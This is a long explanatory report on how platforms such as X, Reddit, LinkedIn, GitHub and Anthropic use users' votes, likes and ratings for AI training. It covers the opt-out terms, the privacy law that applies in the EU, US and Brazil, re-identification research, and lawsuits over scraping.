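X also covers posts and interactions in separate documents. The licence in its terms of 9 October 2026, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Content License Including AI Training*, lets X use posts for any purpose, including AI training, and make them available to other companies. X's privacy policy lists likes, reposts and bookmarks among the information it collects, according to ConductAtlas' *User interactions with others content collected* (2026). The division makes little practical difference to X, because the policy also allows it to train models on the information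 it collects, as a separate ConductAtlas record shows.

JD Supra's *LinkedIn's New Generative-AI Policy* lists poll responses, activity in groups and feedback on AI features among the data LinkedIn may use for training. A like on an ordinary post probably counts as activity too. Stack Overflow contributors license their content under Creative Commons terms, but the definition of content does not mention votes.

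Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users of its AI assistant, Claude, keep their rights in what they type. But a thumbs-up or thumbs-down counts as feedback, which Anthropic may use "however we choose" without paying for it.

A user can own a post but have no clear right in a vote. Copyright protects a written reply, so Reddit needs its author's permission to copy it or license it to Google. A single upvote contains no writing to protect, and Reddit can record it as a fact about activity on its own site. Any right the voter has to object usually comes from privacy law and depends on whether the record can be linked to them.

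### Changes of terms since 2024

Several companies have changed their terms or settings to allow more AI training. The table covers individual accounts.

| Date | What changed | Default | Where to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | X's users found that it could train Grok on their public posts and their chats with Grok | On | "Grok & Third-Party Collaborators", under "Privacy and safety" |
| 15 November 2024 | X allowed other companies to train on users' data | On | The same menu |
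| 8 October 2025 | Deadline for Claude's existing users to accept new terms that allow training on their chats | Users had to choose | Privacy settings |
| 3 November 2025 | LinkedIn extended training to members in the EU, Canada, Hong Kong and elsewhere | On | "Data for Generative AI Improvement", under "Data privacy" |
| 24 April 2026 | GitHub began training on how people use Copilot | On | Privacy settings |

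X gave the least notice. Engadget's *Here's how to stop Grok's AI models using your tweets for training* found that a help page on opting out had existed since at least May 2024, but that X had never made it clear that everyone was opted in. ABC News' *One Tech Tip* also says X "quietly activated" the setting. When X announced the November change, Fortune (2024) reported that the new policy mentioned an opt-out but didn't explain how to use it. By January 2026, users had to turn off two separate menu items to opt out, according to Roboin Blog (2026). CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that X's terms also changed that month to count prompts and AI answers as content.

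LinkedIn gave members more warning, partly because of pressure from regulators. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2024), had raised concerns about an earlier plan. In September 2025 the ICO said LinkedIn would go ahead after making it easier to object and giving people more time to do so. According to TechRadar's *LinkedIn set to expand AI training on user profiles*, LinkedIn's legal ground is legitimate interest. Sifaoui, Naidu and Schneider (2025), in *LinkedIn shares data with Microsoft and its subsidiaries to train AI models*, say the UK terms also allow training of models belonging to Microsoft, LinkedIn's owner.

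Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) required existing users to select a training setting to keep using Claude after 8 October. If they allowed training, Anthropic would keep their new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the terms permit training unless the user turns it off. That description is fair, but Anthropic still asked users to make a deliberate choice, and a person who has to answer a question is more likely to know about the change than one who has to find a menu.

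GitHub announced its change 30 days in advance. GitHub says its training data can include suggestions that users accepted or modified, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who had previously refused to share this data for product improvement remained opted out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) also allows it to share the data with its owner, Microsoft, but any opt-out still applies there.

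GitHub and Anthropic both exempted business customers from these changes. Training is off by default on business plans, but people with individual accounts have to opt out if they don't want it.

### What an opt-out covers

Opting out of AI training does not always cover a user's ratings. If a Claude user opts out and later clicks thumbs-up, Anthropic may still train on the rated conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. Someone who rates the last answer in a long chat about an illness therefore submits the earlier messages too.

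This exception existed before the 2025 change. Anthropic's previous terms, which it published, ruled out training on private chats except after feedback or a safety flag. Anthropic also does not train on chats in its business products by default, but it may do so if a user clicks a thumbs button. An employee who rates a response could therefore make a work conversation available for training.

Unlike Anthropic, GitHub includes ratings in the data covered by its opt-out, so a user who has opted out can rate a suggestion without contributing to training. Anthropic's rule has some justification, since people who rate an answer are deliberately telling the company what they think. But they may not expect a rating to override their earlier opt-out.

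It is unclear whether turning off X's training setting keeps a like on an ordinary post out of training. Roboin Blog quotes one of the two opt-out items as applying to "your public data" and to interactions with Grok and xAI. X hid users' lists of likes in June 2024, so such a like may be neither public data nor an interaction with Grok.

Opting out late also leaves earlier data in use. GitHub stops collecting data for training when a user opts out, but does not promise to remove what it has already collected. CNPD's *LinkedIn and your data* (2025), a notice from Luxembourg's data protection authority, advised members to object before 3 November because the AI system could not "unlearn" their data afterwards.

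### Defaults and unread terms

Defaults would matter little if most people changed them. The best recent evidence on this comes from website owners. In October 2026, Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million working sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany to study how websites refuse AI training and who makes that decision. Lawenda collected each site's robots.txt file and content from other places where a refusal might appear, then compared the files with templates used by website platforms and hosting companies to tell whether a company or the site's owner had probably written the refusal.

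The share of sites that refused AI training was small, ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Company defaults produced 78% of the Czech refusals and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15–20% in the other countries. Refusals varied much more between companies than between countries.

| Company | How its setting works | Sites refusing AI training |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, a shop platform | Refuses unless the owner changes it | 95% |
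| Shoptet, a shop platform | Refuses unless the owner changes it | 60–67% |
| Cloudflare, a network provider | Owner must turn it on | 0.3–2.1% |
| Squarespace, a website builder | Owner must turn it on | 0.2% |

Archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops show that 23 gained the refusal between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which suggests that Shoptet changed the setting for them. Only about 1% of Shoptet's shops explicitly allowed all uses. Shops that neither refused nor allowed all uses had no AI instruction in the file, and it is unclear how many of their owners had made a choice.

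The Czech and Slovak figures somewhat overstate the role of defaults, because Lawenda's lists came from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.30% of sites refused, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. Defaults accounted for 30% of the refusals in the random sample.

Site owners also differ from people who like posts. Many shopkeepers may not care whether an AI model reads their product descriptions, while an artist on X may care a great deal. Still, the gap between 2.1% and 60% is large enough that defaults probably matter on social networks too. The default there is the opposite, so users who do nothing allow training.

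Most people also accept terms without knowing what is in them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms requiring them to give up their first-born child. Students may be more careless than others, but few people have time to read the terms of every website they use.

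People sometimes react strongly when they learn that their data is used to train AI. *How do terms of service influence social media users dynamics* (2026), a thesis on X's introduction of AI training by default, found that anxiety about privacy spread from creators to other users, engagement declined, and more people intended to leave. People who mostly vote or like posts may object less than creators, who have their own work at stake.

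### The Federal Trade Commission

In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator, warned companies that changing their terms to use more data for AI could be unfair or deceptive if they applied the change to data they already had and disclosed it only by amending the terms. The FTC was applying its existing powers and created no new rule. It cited a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses. Gateway had promised not to share customers' information, then changed its privacy policy and rented the information to marketers.

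X's introduction of Grok training is closer to the practice the FTC described than the later changes by GitHub, LinkedIn and Anthropic are. GitHub and LinkedIn gave notice, and Anthropic applied its new terms only to new or resumed chats. But a resumed chat can contain old messages, so Anthropic's change could still cover some text written under the previous terms.

In March 2024, shortly before it went public, Reddit disclosed that the FTC was conducting a non-public inquiry into the company's sale, licensing or sharing of users' content for AI training. Reddit said it did not believe it had done anything unfair or deceptive. No outcome has been published, but the inquiry may not still be open, because the FTC can close one without telling the public. The inquiry's stated subject was user-generated content, which may or may not have included votes.

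American users otherwise depend largely on what companies choose to offer. David Evan Harris, who teaches AI ethics at the University of California, Berkeley, told PolitiFact that people in the United States have no standardised legal right to opt out of AI training. He said the opt-out settings that some social networks offer are often hard to find.

### Deleting a post, a vote or an account

Reddit automatically notifies the companies that license its data when a user deletes a post or comment, according to its 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic. Google or OpenAI can then remove its copy, but not the post's influence on models already trained. Reddit says scrapers, by contrast, ignore deletions.

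Reddit's description covers posts and comments, and votes are harder to withdraw. If someone cancels an upvote on a reply, a licensee will receive the lower score the next time it requests it, and doesn't need to know whose vote was removed. But if the licensee has already used the old score to make a preference pair, it has no reason to rebuild the pair unless the new score changes which reply ranks higher.

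Deleting an account may not stop a platform from using a person's past contributions. Reddit removes the username from the person's posts and comments but leaves the text online unless the person deletes each item first. A Meta spokesperson told PolitiFact that its AI might still use a person's past public data after they deleted their accounts. Stack Overflow's contributors cannot revoke their licence. When some of them tried to delete or overwrite their answers in protest at the site's 2024 agreement with OpenAI, the site restored the answers and suspended accounts.

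Anthropic promises not to use a deleted chat in future training, but it removes the link to the user's ID from a rated chat before using it. This gives the user some privacy, though it may also make the chat harder to find in the training data if the user later asks for its removal.

### Whether acceptance amounts to consent

Companies can make a reasonable case that users have agreed. A contract can bind people who did not read it if they had fair notice and a chance to decline. Users also get access to the service in return, which X's terms call "sufficient compensation" for the use of their content. People who vote on a public forum know their votes will influence what strangers see, and a model trained on the totals need not reveal anything about any one voter.

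Asking everyone for permission could also distort the data. Lawenda cites research showing that consent to share personal data is selective. If only AI enthusiasts agreed to share their votes, a reward model would learn mainly from their preferences.

Acceptance of terms is even harder to treat as consent when the reactions are old. Someone who upvoted advice about bread in 2015 could not have anticipated a chatbot that learns from the vote. Terms also change after people have gained contacts and written years of posts that they would lose by leaving. According to X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), anyone who kept using X on or after 9 October agreed to the new version. The terms bar class actions where the law permits, so users who object would have to sue separately over data that may be worth little to each of them.

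Lawenda's results raise the legally unsettled question of whether a refusal that Shoptet set by default counts as the shopkeeper's decision. If a developer argues that it doesn't, the same reasoning suggests that a permission that X set by default isn't the user's decision either.

Accepting the terms is good evidence that a user entered a contract, but not that they made an informed choice. Acceptance may be enough for public vote totals, where each person's contribution is tiny and hard to trace, but it is much less satisfactory for a log of everything a person has liked or a private conversation attached to a thumbs-up. In those cases, the answer to a direct question, like the one Anthropic asked its existing users, would be better evidence of consent, provided that a later click did not override it.

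### Paying users

Some economists and technologists want companies to pay for this data. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra et al., 2018) argues that people who produce useful data are doing work and should receive wages. Developers already pay annotators to compare answers, which is similar to what forum voters do for free. Before its share sale, Reddit told investors it was "in the early stages of monetizing" its users, 404 Media reported.

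However, the sums available to each user would be small. Reddit's "other revenue", which includes its licence income, was about 37 cents per daily user in the third quarter of 2026. If Reddit paid all of it to these users, each would receive about $1.50 a year.

Paying users per vote would send most of the money to the most active voters. In the sample of public votes used in *Cura*, the most active 10% of users cast 86% of the votes. If that pattern held for all of Reddit's daily users, the top 10% would get about $13 a year each and everyone else about 23 cents. Payment would also encourage people to vote carelessly or use bots, which would make the votes less useful for training.

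Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also suggest that users could form something like a trade union and bargain together. A large group of Reddit users would have more influence than any individual, because it could threaten to stop posting and voting. It might do better to ask for a working opt-out or for deletion rights that cover votes, since either would probably be worth more to its members than $1.50 a year.

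## How privacy law treats votes, likes and ratings

Privacy law also governs what a platform may do with users' reactions, even after they accept its terms. The main privacy law in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers only personal data. If a vote is personal data, the platform needs a legal ground to store or sell it and must tell the voter what it is doing. The voter can ask for a copy, object to some uses and sometimes demand erasure.

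### Which reactions are personal data

A vote can be information about two people, the voter and the author of the post. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), reasoned similarly about exam marking in *Nowak* (2017), holding that an examiner's comments were personal data about the candidate and that the same information could relate to several people. A score of 212 on a reply about dense bread is likewise personal data about whoever wrote the reply, if someone could work out who that is. Removing the username may not prevent identification, since anyone can search for the reply's text.

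| Form of the reaction | Personal data about the voter? | Personal data about the author? |
|---|---|---|
| Public score | Rarely | Often |
| Single vote with a time but no voter code | Rarely | Often |
| Votes grouped under a code for each voter | Yes for the platform; for a buyer, only if it could identify voters | Often |
| Votes stored with account names | Almost always | Often |
| Thumbs-up with the chat attached | Yes, if the account or the chat identifies the user | No, because a model wrote the answer |

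A public score combines many people's votes, so it rarely identifies voters except in very small groups. If a private forum has three members and two upvote the third's post, the author knows who voted. A developer that trains only on public scores from a large forum has few duties to voters, though it may still have duties to authors.

Votes grouped under a code that replaces the voter's name are the hardest case, because the pattern of votes may be distinctive enough to reveal who the voter is.

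### Identifying people from a few ratings

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the names but kept the ratings and dates. Netflix told subscribers that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably couldn't find them reliably in the data.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed this was wrong. They picked subscribers' records at random and gave a matching program a few ratings from each, with deliberate errors. The program scored every record in the dataset by how closely its ratings and dates matched the sample, giving more weight to obscure films. A film with 100 raters counted 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000. The program accepted the best match only if its score was well above the second-best.

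Eight ratings with dates were enough to single out 99% of Netflix records, even when two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. For the other 32%, they narrowed the possibilities to the equivalent of about eight people. Narayanan and Shmatikov then used public reviews on IMDb, a film website, to find users' Netflix records. Those records suggested the users' political views.

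A larger dataset gives little extra protection against re-identification. Suppose a wrong record has at most a 10% chance of matching each known rating, independently of the others. Its chance of matching m of them is at most 0.1^m, so the chance of any false match among N records is at most N × 0.1^m. For Netflix's 480,000 records, this bound falls below 1% with eight ratings. For Reddit's 130 million daily users, it would take eleven ratings.

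An upvote contains less information than a rating from one to five, but a reaction log records exactly when it was cast. To identify someone in the log, an outsider would need to know some of that person's votes already. That is difficult on Reddit, where votes are mostly secret, although people's comments show which threads they read and when. It would be easier on X, where anyone could see users' lists of likes until June 2024. Someone with old copies of those lists could probably match them to a coded log of likes from the same period.

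### Predicting private traits from likes

A log of reactions can also reveal things the person never stated. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel tested this in 2013 with the Facebook likes of about 58,000 American volunteers. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* explains that they started with a table of 55,000 possible likes, with a 1 wherever a user had liked an item. They reduced this table to 100 components, which combine likes that tend to occur together, and used these to predict users' characteristics.

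Given one gay and one heterosexual man, the model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time. It distinguished Democrats from Republicans 85% of the time, and Black from white Americans 95% of the time. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay groups, so the model relied mainly on indirect clues.

These figures make the predictions sound more reliable than they are for individuals. An 88% success rate on such pairs corresponds roughly to classifying 80% of each group correctly. If 5% of men are gay, such a model would wrongly label so many heterosexual men that only about 17% of the men it labelled gay would be gay.

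Later results are also moderate. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of up to 0.43 between the actual incomes of 2,623 Americans and predictions from their likes and status updates, which explains about 18% of the differences in income. A meta-analysis cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between personality and various online traces. Predictions this weak are still useful to advertisers, and even a wrong guess about someone's sexuality or politics can harm that person.

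### When a like is sensitive, and when it is public

The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveals a person's health, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, among other things. A company may not use such data on the basis of legitimate interest alone. One of a short list of exceptions must also apply, for example because the person has given explicit consent or has "manifestly made public" the data.

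The leading case on likes is *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, which began when Germany's competition authority objected to Meta combining Facebook accounts with data from other websites. The CJEU (2023) ruled that Meta was processing sensitive data if the data it collected about visits to other websites, such as a site about an illness, revealed information in a protected category. This applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive.

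Meta argued that people who click "Like" or "Share" buttons make that information public. The CJEU accepted this only for users who had explicitly chosen beforehand, with full knowledge of the settings, to let an unlimited number of people see it.

The ruling concerned buttons on other companies' websites, but the same reasoning probably applies to likes on a social network. An upvote in a Reddit forum for people with depression may reveal something about the voter's health, and the voter has not made the vote public, because Reddit doesn't show who voted. The case is less clear for likes on X before June 2024. Anyone could see them, but most users had never changed the default, which is hard to call an explicit choice.

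It is also unclear how indirect a clue can be and still count as sensitive data. If statistical predictions count, almost any long list of likes is sensitive, even one of only bands and television shows. A platform can remove the obvious cases by leaving out forums on health, religion, politics and sexuality, but the results from Facebook suggest that the remaining votes would still allow some of the same inferences.

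### Coded votes in a buyer's hands

A platform might replace each voter's name with a code, keep the list that matches codes to names, and sell the coded votes. The closest precedent is *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments, in coded form, to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the people who wrote them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, found that this broke the rules.

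The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release, summarises three findings that would matter to the platform:

- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so a regulator doesn't have to examine its content or effects to establish this.
- Coded data is not personal data for everyone. It may fall outside the law for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify the people concerned.
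- The duty to inform people depends on the position of the organisation that collected the data, at the time of collection. The SRB therefore had to tell people about the transfer even if Deloitte could not identify them.

In *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the CJEU set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back without finally deciding the dispute.

An upvote contains far less than a written comment, but it still expresses an opinion. The platform would therefore have to tell voters who receives their data, even if the data it sells identifies them only by codes. The buyer's duties would depend on what else the buyer knows. A small AI developer might have no practical way to identify anyone, so the file could be anonymous for that developer. Google may know which Reddit threads its signed-in users opened from search results and when. It could perhaps match those visits to votes, which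 could make the same file personal data for Google.

Reddit's contractual ban on using its content to identify people makes identification less likely but cannot make it impossible. The Netflix study shows that identifying someone may take little outside knowledge.

### Could a platform sell its vote logs?

A platform that wants to sell votes without asking each voter would have to rely on legitimate interest, a legal ground that requires it to pass three tests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains how the tests apply to AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024*. A forum would face these tests, for example, if it planned to sell an AI developer ten years of votes, each with its time, the forum and a code for the voter.

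The forum wants income and the developer wants a better reward model. Both aims are lawful, and the CJEU accepted in 2024 that a purely commercial interest can count as a legitimate interest. That case concerned a Dutch tennis association that had passed members' details to sponsors for payment.

To meet the **necessity** test, the forum must show that it could not achieve its aim just as effectively in a way that intrudes less on people's privacy. In the tennis case, the court pointed out that the association could have asked its members first. The forum could also provide hourly vote totals, which would let the developer correct for a reply's age. It could remove suspicious accounts and limit the weight of very active voters itself, then sell only the corrected results. Voter codes are necessary only if the developer needs to do something that the forum can't do for it, such as building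 a model of each voter's taste.

The forum must then balance its interests against those of the voters, including what they could reasonably expect. Few people who voted ten years ago expected a company to sell their voting history, and some of those voters were children. The forum could improve its case by leaving out sensitive topics, changing each voter's code every month, and giving voters time to object before the sale.

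The full log would probably fail the necessity test, and the votes on sensitive topics would need an exception such as explicit consent. The hourly totals would rarely be personal data about voters. European law therefore makes the full log, the most valuable form of voting data, the hardest to sell, although no court has ruled on such a sale.

### Meta, X and the Irish regulator

Regulators and courts have applied the same ground to training on social media posts. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) takes the lead because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there.

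Meta paused its plans to train AI on Europeans' posts in June 2024 at the DPC's request. In April 2025 it announced that it would go ahead, using public posts and comments by adults as well as people's conversations with Meta AI. The DPC said on 21 May that Meta had improved its notices, its objection form and its measures to remove identifying details. It let Meta proceed without formally approving the plan, and asked for a report on how well the safeguards worked.

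A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to block Meta's planned AI training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, and Meta started training a few days later. The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and no equally effective alternative, and it gave weight to people's ability to object or make their posts private. It also took a narrow view of the ban on sensitive data, partly because Meta was not trying to learn about particular people. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's position that a company's aim does not matter. The court was ruling on an urgent request, so its decision did not finally settle whether the training was lawful.

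The ruling offers limited support for selling vote logs. Meta was using posts that people had published under their accounts, whereas most votes are not public. Meta also was not selling a record of individuals' behaviour to another company.

X began training Grok on European users' posts without the same preparation. The DPC went to Ireland's High Court in August 2024, and X agreed to stop using posts it had collected from EU users between 7 May and 1 August. It made that commitment permanent in September. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had a lawful ground for training Grok on public posts. That inquiry was still open in February 2026, when the DPC started a separate inquiry into sexualised images made with Grok.

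### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law, in November 2025. The part that delays some deadlines in the EU's AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the changes to the GDPR are still proposals.

The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data so that information would count as personal for a company only if that company could identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, according to Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). This resembles the CJEU's approach to coded data, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Commission also wanted the GDPR to name AI training as a possible legitimate interest.

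Member states changed their position on using personal data to train AI. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a draft by the Council, which represents their governments, rejected the proposal. A compromise in June also left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But on 21 October, the Council announced a position that brought the idea back as Article 88bis, in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

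Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the main points of the Council's text:

| Subject | Council's position |
|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Unchanged |
| Coded data | Not personal for a third party that cannot identify the people; personal again if passed to someone who can |
| AI development and operation | May rely on legitimate interest, with safeguards and a right to object |
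| Sensitive data in AI training | Allowed only as an incidental remainder; companies must delete what they find or, if they can't, keep it out of answers and away from third parties |

The rule on coded data would make a small developer more certain that it can buy coded votes without taking on GDPR duties. The platform would still need a legal ground for selling them, because it holds the list of names. Article 88bis would make it easier to show a legitimate interest in AI training, but that is already the easiest of the three tests to meet. A platform that deliberately sold votes from a forum about depression would find it hard to argue that the health data was incidental.

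The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* that the article would make AI companies' use of personal data automatically lawful, and that the promised safeguards already exist. It has a fair point about the safeguards, since the right to object is already in the GDPR. But "automatically" overstates the change if, as Cornelißen says, the balancing test remains, because a company would still have to weigh people's interests. The new wording might nevertheless encourage courts to favour AI developers.

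None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament should agree on its own position in February 2027. The Parliament's political groups were still far from agreement in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission must then negotiate a final text.

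### The United States and Brazil

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. California's Consumer Privacy Act is the most important state law for technology companies. Its definition of personal information includes a person's interactions with a website and any inferences about their preferences, so it covers votes that a company can link to someone.

California's law differs from European law mainly in that a Californian company usually doesn't need a legal ground to sell data about people's votes, likes and ratings, and can sell it until the person opts out. California's law also excludes information that people have made available to the general public, whereas the GDPR still protects public posts. This exception would probably cover a public like on X from before June 2024, but it would not cover a Reddit vote.

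U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in July 2025 that would let people sue companies for training AI on their personal data without express consent. A default setting or a clause in the terms of service would not count as express consent.

Brazil's law is closer to Europe's. In July 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it disobeyed. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August after Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier to object. Brazil and Ireland both halted Meta's training for a time, then allowed it with better notices and a right to object, but without requiring Meta to ask for consent.

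### Erasing a vote from a trained model

The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, for example if they successfully object to its use or if a company used it unlawfully. A platform can easily delete a vote from its log. Whether the right also covers a reward model trained on that vote depends on whether the model contains personal data.

Under the EDPB's opinion, an AI model counts as anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract training data about a person from it, or obtain such data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. A chatbot may fail this test by outputting someone's address, but a reward model should pass more easily because it only returns a number. An outsider might tell from unusually confident scores that a particular pair was in the training data, but a pair made from public scores doesn't reveal who voted.

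By contrast, a reward model that learns each person's taste typically stores a set of numbers for each voter, which it uses to predict what that voter would like. Kosinski and colleagues similarly summarised each Facebook user with 100 components. The voter's numbers are personal data if the developer can link them to the voter, but they are easy to find and delete.

The reliable way to remove a person's votes from the rest of the model is to retrain it without them. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a method that takes less computation, which divides the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each. If there are 20 parts and all of one person's votes are in the same part, the developer has to retrain only one of the 20 models. But the developer must keep a record that identifies each voter and the part containing their votes. A developer that has discarded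 this information may be unable to act on a deletion request, and the GDPR doesn't require it to keep identifying details just for that purpose.

Retraining a model without a particular vote would also usually change the model very little, since a single upvote rarely decides a preference pair. Erasure matters more for a thumbs-up with a private chat attached.

Regulators can go further when a company had no right to use the data. The EDPB says they can order the company to delete the dataset, or the model if deleting the dataset isn't enough and the measure is proportionate. In the United States, the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the face recognition models it had trained on users' photos in a 2021 case. Since 2025, California's law has stated that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it, but a reward model would seldom fit that description.

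An order to delete a reward model might have little practical effect if the developer has already used the model to train an assistant. The assistant works without the reward model and would keep the behavior it learned in training unless the order also covered the assistant.

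## What platforms can enforce in court

A platform that catches a developer scraping its votes can't easily sue for copyright infringement. American copyright protects original expression, and a post's score of 212 is a fact about how people voted. In *Feist* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that copyright does not protect facts, however much work someone put into collecting them. Vote totals are counts, which distinguishes them from the numbers courts have sometimes protected for expressing an expert's judgement, such as estimated prices for collectable coins.

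Copyright usually covers the replies people vote on, but in the United States only an owner or exclusive licensee can sue for infringement, and Reddit's licence to the replies is non-exclusive. The users who wrote them could sue, but a single reply is rarely worth the cost, and AI companies have had some success arguing that training is fair use, an exception to copyright.

Platforms have therefore turned to contract, property and competition law, and to a US ban on bypassing technical locks. Most of the recent rulings came early in lawsuits, before either side had to prove its facts.

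### Reddit's state-law claims against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court on 4 June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had copied its content to train Claude. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists five claims, none of them for copyright infringement:

- breach of contract, for scraping in violation of Reddit's user agreement
- unjust enrichment, for profiting from the content without paying
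- trespass to chattels, for interfering with Reddit's property, in this case its servers
- tortious interference, for disrupting Reddit's contracts with its users
- unfair competition, under a California business statute

Anthropic moved the case to a federal court in July, arguing that Reddit's claims were really about copying and that the federal Copyright Act therefore overrides them. In a filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, Anthropic wrote that "these mere labels" could not change the substance of the suit. Reddit replied that each claim contains something a copyright claim does not require, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Insists Anthropic AI-Scraping Suit Isn't A Copyright Case* (2025).

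The Copyright Act overrides a state-law claim if copyright covers the kind of material involved and the claim protects a right equivalent to copyright. On 30 March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson sent Reddit's scraping case against Anthropic back to state court. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she thought Reddit's content probably met the first condition, but that none of the five claims met the second. She thought the claims concerned how Anthropic got access, the strain on Reddit's servers, Reddit's privacy promises to users, and misleading statements by Anthropic.

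Thompson also wrote that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic and that Anthropic knowingly disrupted Reddit's contracts with its users. She was relying on Reddit's complaint and had to decide only which court should hear the case, so she did not rule on either of those claims. The company that moves a case to federal court must show that the case belongs there, and any doubt counts against that company.

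The state court must still decide whether Anthropic accepted Reddit's user agreement and whether Anthropic broke it. At the March hearing, Anthropic's lawyer agreed with Thompson that the agreement lets bots visit the site but forbids scraping, but called the contract "an allegation of a bargain". Anthropic can probably raise copyright law as a defence again. By late September 2026, it had not had to answer Reddit's allegations on their merits.

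Reddit's trespass claim against Anthropic looks weak. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that electronic trespass requires harm to a computer system or its functioning. Reddit alleges about 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots. Apollo, the app that closed over Reddit's API charges, used to send Reddit that many requests every 37 seconds. In 2000 a federal court did stop a company from crawling eBay with bots that accounted for only 1–2% of the site's traffic, but those bots made about 100,000 requests a day, and the ruling came before *Hamidi*.

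### X's claims against Bright Data

X made similar claims against Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells public web data. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup, of the same federal court as Thompson, dismissed X's complaint, though X could ask to amend it. Alsup found that X had not described any real harm to its servers. He also held that X could not use its terms of service to stop others from copying and selling public posts, because this would conflict with the Copyright Act.

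X's users own their posts, and some may be happy for others to copy them. Copyright law allows fair use and leaves some material free for anyone to take. Enforcing X's terms would have let X override both its users' wishes and these limits on copyright. Alsup also objected that X claimed an owner's power to exclude copiers while enjoying legal protection as a host of other people's posts.

Alsup and Thompson reached different results partly because they applied different tests. Thompson asked whether each claim required something beyond what a copyright claim requires. Alsup asked whether enforcing the claim would undermine the system Congress set up. A contract claim can pass Thompson's test and fail Alsup's, so Anthropic could try Alsup's argument in the state court, though that court is free to reject it.

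A platform also must show that the scraper agreed to the contract and that the contract covers what the scraper did. Meta lost a contract claim against Bright Data in January 2024 because Meta's terms did not forbid collecting public pages while logged out. Reddit's planned login requirement would make such a claim easier to win, since account holders have to accept the user agreement.

### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

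Reddit's other lawsuit concerns posts that scrapers copied from Google's search results. SerpApi sends automated searches to Google and sells the results. Its customers include Nvidia, Uber and the AI answer engine Perplexity, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

In a complaint filed in New York in October 2025, Reddit (2025) alleged that SerpApi and two other companies had opened almost three billion search results pages containing Reddit content during two weeks in July. Reddit also says it planted a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity was using its content within hours.

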